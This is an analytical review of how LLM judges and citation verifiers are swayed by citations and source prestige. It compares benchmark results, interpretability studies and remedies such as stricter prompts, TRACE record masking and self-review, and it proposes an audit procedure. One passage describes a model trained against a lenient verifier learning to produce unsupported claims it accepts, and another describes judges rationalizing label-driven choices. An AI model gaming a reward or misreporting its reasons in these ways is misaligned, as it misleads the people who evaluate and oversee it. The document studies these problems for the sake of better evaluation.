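| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | Reported increase, in points | Errors on false claims with an invented citation |
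|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 3.2 | About the same |

For the three models that responded to the full set, the reported increase is smaller than the difference between the columns by up to one point, perhaps because it uses a different baseline.

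Invented citations raised errors on true claims in all seven models, and real citations did so in six. The largest increase from real citations was 15.6 points, for GPT 5.4 mini. Invented citations raised that model's errors by 19.6 points, so most of that increase also occurred with real citations.

Khurana and colleagues' own figures contradict their statement that every model does worst on true claims with invented citations. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2 percent of uncited false claims, compared with 24.1 percent of true claims with invented citations. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse on uncited false claims (19.4 percent against 16.3).

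The results on false claims make deference to authority a poor explanation for three of the models. A model that trusts citations should accept more claims, both true and false, when a citation is added. If an error means denying a true claim or accepting a false one, Llama did the opposite. With an invented citation, its acceptance fell from about 79 to 56 percent for true claims and from about 40 to 26 percent for false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini changed in the same directions. Citations seem to have made these three models more doubtful.

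Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models made more errors on both kinds of claim. Khurana and colleagues suggest that citations work as an endorsement for these models, but an endorsement should have reduced errors on true claims. The figures would fit better with the explanation that citations distracted the models from the claims.

The wording of a citation mattered more than the prestige of its source. Error rates differed by 4 to 17 points between citation formats, and "According to [source]" was among the two worst formats for five of the seven models. Error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between the four tiers of prestige, with no consistent order. On the sign account, prestige should have some effect, since a famous journal is usually a better sign of reliability than an obscure one. Venue did affect how Jinadu and colleagues' models chose between papers, but those models could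 compare venues side by side.

All seven models made more errors on legal claims when the citation came from another field. The gap was largest for DeepSeek V3.2, which made errors on 7 percent of legal claims with a legal citation and 36 percent with one from another field. The models evidently considered the source's subject to some extent, which the form account doesn't predict. In other fields the results were mixed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no sensitivity to the citation's field.

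AuthorityBench is only indirect evidence about judges, and its scoring method makes the errors hard to interpret. The scorer, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label and the details of the citation with each response. If a model said that a true claim was correct and repeated the invented source as proof, the scorer could have called this a hallucination. Accepting the citation would then increase errors on true claims even though the model had not denied the claim. The scorer is also an LLM judge, so citations could have affected its verdicts.

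Khurana and colleagues report that two researchers who checked a sample of 1,500 responses agreed 90.7 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. For yes-or-no labels, 90.7 percent agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.82, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison. One figure may measure how well the scorer agreed with people, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

The general-knowledge results need extra caution because the "real" citations there were irrelevant to the claims. General knowledge also had the highest error rates for true claims with invented citations: 69 to 78 percent for GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama. The results for science, medicine and law are better evidence of how models treat a source that could plausibly support the claim.

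### The reasons judges give

A judge's explanation might be more direct evidence of why it preferred an answer. In TraceJudgeBench, the judges gave a short reason with each verdict, and Zhao and colleagues searched a selection of these reasons for words about sources and citations. For the edited pairs, the table shows the percentage of reasons that contained such words.

| Judge and questions | When the cited answer won | When the judge called a tie |
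|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, HotpotQA | 100 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HotpotQA | 100 | 40.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, FinQA | 100 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, HotpotQA | 100 | 15.6 |

Every reason given for choosing a cited answer mentioned its sources, often describing the answer as better supported, easier to verify or easier to trace. By contrast, the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study rarely mentioned the labels that influenced them.

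The 100 percent figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two answers in each pair differed only in the citation and a judge that preferred the cited one had little else to mention. The ties are more informative. GPT-5.5 also mentioned sources in nearly all of its ties, so its mentions are almost no evidence of whether the citation affected its verdict. For DeepSeek, mentions were about six times as common in wins as in ties, which suggests a closer connection between mentions and verdicts. Claude mentioned sources in 97.1 percent of its ties on natural pairs, so the connection varies with the material even for one judge.

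Zhao and colleagues distinguish noticing a cue from using it, and they treat the reasons as supporting evidence, not proof of a cause. A keyword search also can't distinguish "the sources make this answer stronger" from "the sources add nothing".

The output format is another reason for caution, because the judges named the winner before giving a reason. A model writes its output in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the verdict, although a model that reasons privately beforehand might have considered the same point. The change in win rates when only source names are added is better evidence that the names influence these judges.

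### Inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a prompt. Xu, Li and colleagues did this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), with judges that scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made seven kinds of surface edit, one of which was to have a language model insert a plausible academic citation.

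The favorable citations had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, the judge that Xu and colleagues studied most closely. Its scores rose by an average of 0.02 points over nine sets of questions, with small gains on some and small losses on others. An unfavorable version of the edit lowered its scores by 0.79 points. The main studies of added citations used pairwise judging, so citations may help an answer mainly when the judge compares it with one that lacks them. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the larger judges in those studies might also reward citations when scoring a single answer.

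Xu and colleagues then compared the hidden states for edited and unedited answers in cases where the edit had clearly moved the score. The differences lay along a few directions, which varied with the kind of edit. To test whether such a direction could change a score, they added it to the hidden state of one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original state, *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding the direction to an unedited answer's state lowered the score, as the edit had, and subtracting it from an edited answer's state returned the score nearly to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

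The steering experiment covered three unfavorable edits chosen to represent the rest, so its results concern surface cues in general more than citations. Xu and colleagues claim only that steering along the direction is enough to change a score, not that the judge normally relies on it. The finding also doesn't favor any of the three accounts, because a judge with a good reason to doubt an answer would need an internal state that represents that doubt, and changing that state could also lower the score.

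Another of their results is more relevant to Zhao and colleagues' distinction between noticing a cue and using it. A classifier could tell unfavorably edited answers from unedited ones using the hidden states, with an AUC of about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting whether the judge would lower its score was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on unfamiliar sets of questions. The hidden states thus reflected many edits that did not change the score.

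Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied how three small models deferred to experts when answering medical exam questions. A hint attributed a wrong answer to one of four people, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut their accuracy to between 15 and 34 percent. Hints from more junior people reduced accuracy less.

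This graded response fits the sign account, because physicians are right more often than students. The models answered only about 60 percent of all questions correctly on their own, so deferring to a physician could be a good policy if such hints were usually genuine. The experimenters made every hint in this test wrong, and the models could not have known this in advance.

Joswin and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the correct answer from hidden states produced without a hint, then applied them to states produced with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma 2 9B changed its answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell in the late layers from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

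That conclusion goes too far. The low accuracy shows that the hinted answer had replaced the correct one where the classifiers were applied, but the model could still hold the correct answer elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons correctly that a diabetic patient would have low bicarbonate, then chooses the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is raised. The model still had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it to the choice.

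They also found no general direction for trusting authority. Adding the change that a hint had produced on a particular question reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the switched answers, but adding the average change over all questions did almost nothing. This may be partly because each hint also named an option, so the average mixes changes toward A, B, C and D.

Neither paper examined a judge choosing between a cited answer and a plain one. A closer test would give a judge the same answer with a relevant citation and with an irrelevant one, then swap the hidden states at the citation's words between the two versions. If the verdicts swapped too, the judge would be using information about what the source is, not responding to the citation's form alone.

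### What "better overall" allows

The ordinary TraceJudgeBench prompt asks which response is "better overall for the task". If a judge can reasonably count traceability toward that, GPT-5.5 made no mistake in preferring cited answers, even though the experimenters excluded this criterion by setting a tie as the correct verdict.

GPT-5.5's other verdicts make this defense plausible. It rewarded named sources, penalized empty citation blocks and never chose a cited answer over a more complete uncited one. Someone who valued traceability but cared more about a complete argument would choose much the same way. The defense works less well for DeepSeek, which preferred the empty block in about 12 percent of comparisons even though the block gave the reader nothing to trace.

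The judge still can't tell whether a citation leads anywhere. Most of the links Rao and colleagues tested opened, so a displayed link is a fair sign that the reader will find a page, though not that the page supports the claim. But the judge would give an invented link the same credit, so even a judge that rewards traceability is relying on the presence of a link as a sign of it.

The three judges received the same instructions, so the wording of the prompt also can't explain why they differed so much. On the same HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer almost twice as often as DeepSeek. If "better overall" includes traceability, DeepSeek missed a real advantage in about half of its verdicts, and if it doesn't, GPT-5.5 was wrong in most of its verdicts.

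Citations to the wrong source would test the defense more strictly. An experimenter could add a well-formatted citation to the answer about Ed Wood, but have it point to an article about a different filmmaker. A reader who followed it would find nothing about the claim, so a judge that rewards traceability should prefer the answer without the citation, or at least rate the two equally. Without such a test, GPT-5.5's preference for source names could be due either to their usefulness to readers or to the mere presence of a name.

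## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

An evaluator who doesn't want citations to affect the verdict can hide them, tell the judge to ignore them, or have the judge review its own decision. If citations should count, the evaluator can give the judge the cited sources to read. Any of these methods can make the judge worse at picking the better answer.

### Telling the judge to ignore citations

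Zhao and colleagues wrote five judging prompts, each stricter than the last. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the more complete answer in the 100 pairs where the cited answer lacked a step.

| Level | Instruction, in short | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pick the better answer overall, or call a tie | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 1 | Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
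| 2 | Ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99 | 91 | 82.5 |
| 3 | Judge correctness first, and use completeness of support only as a tiebreaker | 99 | 71.5 | 79 |
| 4 | Call a tie if both final answers are correct and only presentation or support differs | 2 | 11 | 15 |

Almost all the other verdicts were ties. Stricter prompts therefore made the judges less able to pick the better candidate when the difference was real but moderate, although GPT-5.5 lost almost none of this ability before level 4.

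Much of the improvement came with the mildest warning, level 1. In the pairs where the plain answer was only slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 had picked the cited answer half the time under the ordinary prompt. At level 1, none of the three judges ever picked it, and the warning lowered their resolution on the other set by at most 3 points. Its effect on equivalent answers is less clear, because Zhao and colleagues report those pairs only for an ordinary and a strict prompt. The strict prompt produced ties in at least 99.8 percent of verdicts. In the ranking test, level 3 reduced the number of times GPT-5.5 chose the cited full answer over the equivalent plain one from 371 to 2 out of 400.

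Claude's drop at level 3 is a real failure, because the prompt lets the judge break a tie on completeness of support, and an answer with a missing step is less complete. At level 4 the prompt tells the judge to ignore differences in "support-chain detail", so the correct verdict under that prompt is a tie. The collapse there mostly reflects instruction-following, and Zhao and colleagues treat level 4 as a stress test, not a recommended prompt. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight judge, picked the better answer more often at level 4 (52 percent) than at level 3 (43 percent), apparently because it followed the stricter instruction less well.

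At level 3, Claude's ties matched the annotators' ties little more often than chance would predict. The annotators called 9 of the 100 pairs ties. Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 pairs, and about 5 of these were among the annotators' 9. Choosing 42 pairs at random would have included about 4 of them.

Most of those ties also depended on the order of the answers. Claude gave 57 tie verdicts across 42 pairs, so it must have tied 15 pairs in both orders and 27 in only one order, and it picked the better answer in the other order. An evaluator who runs both orders and counts a win plus a tie as a win would get the right result on 85 pairs, whereas only 71.5 percent of the individual verdicts were right. The same rule gives the right result on 91 pairs for DeepSeek. The rule seems fairly safe at this level, since neither judge picked the cited version in any of the 400 direct comparisons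 between equivalent full answers.

Which judge becomes less able to tell a better answer from a worse one can depend on the material. Zhao and colleagues built another 50 pairs from the financial questions in FinQA, in which the cited answer skipped a step of the arithmetic. At level 3, Claude still picked the more complete answer 94 percent of the time, while DeepSeek fell to 46 percent. With a reworded level 3 prompt, Claude picked it 91 percent of the time and declared no ties. Unless some replies were unreadable, Claude chose the weaker cited answer in the remaining 9 percent, so even a fairly strict instruction may leave some errors in that answer's favor.

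### Telling a ranker to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues tested two instructions on their eight paper-recommending models. In the mild one, they told the models to consider only technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to disregard author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. In the strong one, headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", they also told the models to disregard author names and publication venues and to judge solely on the abstract.

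| Instruction | Picks that changed after the prestige swap | Justifications that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction may have worked better than these figures suggest, because some picks would change even without any prestige effect. The changes after the inflation of middle-tier papers give a rough estimate of that background rate, since they seemed to be mostly chance and stayed at 21 to 22 percent with or without the strong instruction. By that estimate, the rate after the swap was about 22 points above background with the neutral prompt and 10 points above it with the strong one, so the instruction would have removed about half of the prestige effect. Jinadu and colleagues instead conclude that instructions help against swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. Repeated runs of unchanged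 prompts would show which reading is right.

The mild instruction raised the rate of changed picks by 3.9 points for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 pooled, but lowered it by 5.7 points for the five small open models. The rise, 29 more changed picks out of 750, is statistically significant for the three models together (*p* = 0.02) but not for any one of them. The evidence is also weaker than 750 separate trials would provide, because all three models answered the same 250 queries. One possible cause of the rise is that the mild wording doesn't mention venues, which influenced picks the most in the pilot. A model that ignores citation counts and h-indices may rely more on the venue. The strong wording differs from the mild wording in both emphasis and coverage, so the experiment can't show whether naming the venue helped.

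Mentions of prestige fell by about three-quarters under the strong instruction, but changed picks fell by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap" and warn that checking only the models' explanations would make the remedy look more effective than it was. The warning is sound, but the prompts created part of the gap because both instructions also told the models to justify their choice on technical merit or research content alone. A model could comply with that by leaving prestige out of its explanation without changing how it chose.

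The experiment also did not measure resolution, because nobody rated which paper best answered each query. A model that always picked the first paper on the list would have a change rate of zero, so the strong instruction may have made the recommendations better or only more stable.

### Comparing records instead of answers

One way to keep citations from biasing a judge is to hide them. Zhao and colleagues tested a method called TRACE, which does this by splitting the judging into two calls to the model.

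In the first call, the model turns both answers into records with the same fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that connects them, any missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, citation markers, passage numbers and the number of sources. In the second call, the judge compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

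For the question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, the records might look like this (an illustration made to the paper's description):

| Field | Answer without a citation | Answer with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Coahuila, Mexico | Coahuila, Mexico |
| Supporting facts | Evidence about the Mascogos | Evidence about the Mascogos |
| Reasoning | Connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles | None |
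| Missing support | None | No connection between the two groups |

With TRACE, five judges picked the more complete answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of comparisons and never picked the weaker cited answer. On equivalent pairs from HotpotQA, all three commercial judges returned only ties with a two-call version of the method. The choice of fields matters because an earlier version, which kept only information relevant to correctness, could discard the differences in support that the judge needed.

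The main objection, which Zhao and colleagues raise themselves, is that the first call may already do the judging. In the example, the last row makes the winner nearly obvious, so the second call only has to read that row. The model's input also still includes the citations when it writes the records, so a preference for cited answers could affect what it lists as missing. Rerunning the test without the "missing support" field would show how much the second comparison contributes.

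TRACE may also find differences that people don't. Claude picked the plain answer in every comparison on the 100 pairs, including the 9 that both annotators called ties. In 400 comparisons with TRACE in the ranking test, DeepSeek preferred the cited full answer 23 times and the equivalent plain one 5 times. Under the ordinary prompt, it preferred the cited answer 4 times and the plain one once. Small differences in how the model wrote the two records could have turned what should have been ties into wins.

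TRACE used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) as a single call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. At GPT-5.5's prices, it cost $18.60 to $21.60 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with roughly $3.60 for an ordinary judge. Cost probably rose faster than token use because the records are output, which providers usually charge more for than input.

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, found that verdicts can get worse when judges see only written records of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets with human preferences. Each model used four methods: giving an ordinary verdict; listing criteria and evidence before the verdict in the same call; writing a record of both answers, without being allowed to say which was better, and then judging from that record alone; and writing a separate record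 of each answer and comparing the two.

| Method | Calls | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Tokens Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Evidence first, same call | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| One record of both answers | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Separate records | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Compared with ordinary verdicts, judging from one record of both answers raised the share of pairs on which the verdict depended on the answers' order from 10.9 to 18.9 percent for Claude and from 8.3 to 15.9 percent for GPT-5. A natural explanation is that the record omits or blurs details, and the final call can't consult the answers to recover them. Singh notes that the method changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

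Differences between the tests could explain why TRACE did so well. In Zhao and colleagues' pairs, the weaker answer always had the same kind of fault, and TRACE's records have a field for that fault. Singh's answers came from ordinary conversations, retrieved passages and value-laden questions, where many kinds of difference can matter. Singh also measured agreement with people, who may themselves be swayed by presentation. Some of the agreement may therefore have been lost because the records removed that bias, but this wouldn't explain why order mattered more.

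Singh recommends that the final judge see the answers as well as the record, but for citation bias this would bring back the cue that masking is meant to remove. A simpler compromise is a script that deletes only reference lists and citation markers, which needs no extra model call and keeps all of the reasoning. But it would miss phrases such as "according to a Stanford study", and like any masking of sources, it is unsuitable when the evaluator wants to reward traceability.

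### Having the judge check itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares warning the judge before its verdict with having it review the verdict afterwards. In the review, the judge receives a definition of authority bias, critiques its verdict for signs of that bias, and uses the critique to decide again. The paper also tests critiques from RBD-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to detect four other biases. The table gives the percentage of 500 pairs in which each judge picked the correct answer over a wrong one with fake citations.

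| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-review | Review by RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The warning worked at least as well as self-review for all three judges and needs no extra calls. The warning corrected 62 of the 106 errors Claude made under the ordinary prompt, while self-review corrected 28.

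One case shows why the review missed so many failures. Asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed, Claude chose the answer that said he had documented a link with vaccination. In its review, Claude recognized that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly. The review prompt has the judge decide whether bias influenced the verdict, not whether the verdict is right, and answer "No" in ambiguous cases, so a judge can identify an error without correcting it.

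The review also depended on the prompt naming the right bias. When the prompt asked Claude only to look for "any systematic bias", accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.8 percent, or 10 more correct answers out of 500. Defining seven biases without saying which one applied worked as well as defining authority bias alone.

These results probably overstate how well the warning works. The cited answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge that always rejected cited answers would score 100 percent. The warning also tells the judge not to penalize answers for "lacking citations or sounding unsure", which covers the correct answers, since they were rewritten to sound casual and hedged. To detect overcorrection, the test needs pairs in which the cited answer is right and the casual one is wrong. It also needs the original, unedited pairs, because some errors may come from the judge being unable to tell which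 answer is right, and Gemma's 51 percent is close to chance.

Another approach is to make the judge set out its evidence before it states a preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) hid, revealed or swapped the labels on the same texts to test whether judges' explanations reflect the texts or only justify a choice that a label had suggested. The judges often produced explanations to fit the label. Structured step-by-step reasoning and a method called Proof-Before-Preference both reduced this. The experiments covered only summaries and have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how reliable the improvement is. The measures also concern explanations, so a label could still influence a judge's choice even if the judge explained itself more faithfully.

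Writing down evidence doesn't ensure that a judge will use it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list in view. They sometimes chose one side when the evidence was mixed and they could have given a neutral verdict. In most of these cases, the judge had listed the evidence against its own verdict. The two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases. Similarly, in Singh's results, listing evidence first in a single call made Claude write 46 percent more tokens but hardly changed either judge's agreement with people.

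Retraining is the most expensive of these remedies, and it can have side effects. When Schuster and colleagues trained a model to be less influenced by repetition, its preference for a government source over no source also weakened.

### Giving the judge the source

Hiding citations makes sense when they shouldn't affect the judgment, but when they should, judging them requires checking whether the sources support the claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a system that does this in three stages. First, a program splits a report into sentences and matches each with its citations. The system then downloads the cited pages. Finally, it tests whether each link works, whether the page is on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. An LLM judge does the last two tests using the page's text.

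They tested 14 models that wrote cited reports after searching the web. These are the results for some of the larger models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

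A judge that could check only links and relevance would put GPT-5.4 well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude's sources supported its claims somewhat more often. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Working links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout, so a judge checking only those would have missed the decline.

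The support figures may be too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a source can be judged not to support a sentence the writer never meant it to cover. The support test also counts a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. The judge is an LLM, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. A sample that small gives only a rough error rate. If 5 of 50 judgments were wrong, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 percent.

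The direction of a verifier's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose it passes 47.7 percent of claims, as in GPT-5.4's case. If its only error is rejecting 20 percent of supported claims, the true share of supported claims is 47.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 60 percent. If its only error is accepting 20 percent of unsupported claims, the true share is (47.7 − 20) ÷ 0.8, or about 35 percent.

### How equal scores can hide opposite errors

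Researchers often summarize a verifier's accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of supported claims that the verifier accepts, *FP* the number of unsupported claims that it accepts, and *FN* the number of supported claims that it rejects. Two invented verifiers each check 100 claims, of which 60 are supported:

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
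|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 60 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 30 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| F1 | 120 ÷ 150 = 0.80 | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 |

Two verifiers, one lenient and one strict, both have an F1 of 0.80, but the lenient one accepts three-quarters of the unsupported claims and the strict one accepts none. An evaluator choosing by F1 would have no reason to prefer either. Shah and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues in which citation judges made the lenient verifier's error, accepting claims that the cited passage didn't warrant. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which the ranking of citation verifiers depended on how the researchers scored errors.

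The difference matters more when the verifier's verdict is a training reward. Suppose a model earns one point for each cited claim that the verifier accepts. With the lenient verifier, a supported claim earns 1 point and an unsupported one earns 0.75 on average, so the model gets most of the reward by attaching any citation, and finding a source that supports the claim adds only 0.25. With the strict verifier, the averages are 0.67 and 0, so the model gains much more from finding a supporting source. But if the supported claims that the strict verifier rejects are those that require some inference, the model may also learn to avoid such claims, even when they are correct, and stay close to the source's wording.

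Training can also raise a verifier's error rate above its level in testing. The 0.75 is an average over ordinary unsupported claims, some of which the verifier always accepts and some of which it always rejects. A model that learns which of these claims the verifier accepts will write more of them, and its reward will rise without its citations improving. Developers therefore need to recheck the verifier on the trained model's answers, preferably against human judgments. They should also count a source that doesn't open as a failure, as L-MARS does.

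### Matched controls for a source check

A verifier that rejected every citation would catch every bad one, so a test also needs good citations that look like bad ones. Shah and colleagues built such controls for their experiment on outdated internet standards. For each of 48 replaced standards, they wrote four answers to questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this?"

| Answer cites | Date in the question | Correct verdict |
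|---|---|---|
| The old standard | After its replacement | Reject |
| The new standard | The same date | Accept |
| The old standard | Before its replacement | Accept |
| Another old standard, which a newer one updated but didn't replace | After the update | Accept |

The third answer shows whether a judge objects to anything old. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, and would have looked excellent if the test had included only outdated citations. The fourth answer shows whether a judge objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. Shah and colleagues also counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason, since a judge could reject the answer for an unrelated fault.

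The experimenters then tried to repair the damage done by an incomplete record of replacements. Changing "in force" to the strictly true "no replacement recorded" didn't help. Labeling the record an unverified note or warning that it had gaps restored most of the lost catches for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the improvement was statistically significant only for the first two. Gemma 4 26B recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. When catches returned, false alarms also returned about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. When the judges had no record, all their false alarms about updates involved documents with nearly identical titles.

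A simple lookup, with no language model, finds every replacement that the record lists, so an evaluator could run the lookup separately and let the judge read only the documents. A gap in the record then couldn't override what the judge finds in them. This would keep the benefits of both methods, but also the judge's false alarms about updates.

### Reporting bias, resolution and cost together

Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a remedy should report its effects on bias, resolution, ties and cost together, and their own results show why. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the cited full answer beat an equivalent plain one, the percentage in which the more complete answer beat the incomplete cited one, and the approximate cost relative to an ordinary prompt.

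| Judge | Method | Cited answer wins when equivalent | More complete answer wins | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary prompt | 92.8 | 100 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Level 3 | 0.5 | 99 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | TRACE | 0 | 99 | 5 to 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary prompt | 36.8 | 100 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level 3 | 0 | 71.5 | about 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TRACE | 0.3 | 100 | 5 to 6 |
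| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Ordinary prompt | 1.0 | 99.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Level 3 | 0 | 79 | about 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | TRACE | 5.8 | 97 | 5 to 6 |

For GPT-5.5, level 3 did almost exactly as well as TRACE at about a fifth of the cost. DeepSeek had hardly any bias on these answers, and both remedies made it worse. TRACE had a clear advantage over level 3 only for Claude. Even for Claude, an evaluator could run level 3 on 40 percent more questions (1 ÷ 0.715 = 1.4) and get as many decisive verdicts for about a quarter of TRACE's cost, provided the ties don't fall mainly on one kind of difference.

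Another option is to switch judges, but agreement with human preferences is not enough to choose one by. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* points out that an agreement score can hide a judge's biases, because two judges can agree with people equally often and still reward quite different features.

A compact audit could go as follows:

1. Decide whether traceability counts, and write the decision into the prompt. If it counts, give the judge the sources or a verifier's results.
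2. Collect four kinds of pairs from the material that the judge will actually assess: equivalent answers with and without a citation, pairs in which the plain answer is better, pairs in which the cited answer is better, and pairs in which one answer cites a source that doesn't support it. Have people confirm the correct verdicts.
3. Run the current prompt, a mild warning and any more expensive remedy on the same pairs, in both orders. Repeat some comparisons unchanged to measure random variation.
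4. For each method, report the signed effect on equivalent pairs, the share of better answers picked, the share of ties and the cost per 1,000 comparisons. Keep the results for better plain answers and better cited answers separate, because a judge that has learned to distrust citations will do well on the first and badly on the second.
5. If a verifier is involved, report how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones, not just a combined score.
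6. Set the largest acceptable bias and loss of resolution before looking at the results, then choose the cheapest method that meets both limits. Run the audit again when the judge, the prompt or the kind of question changes.
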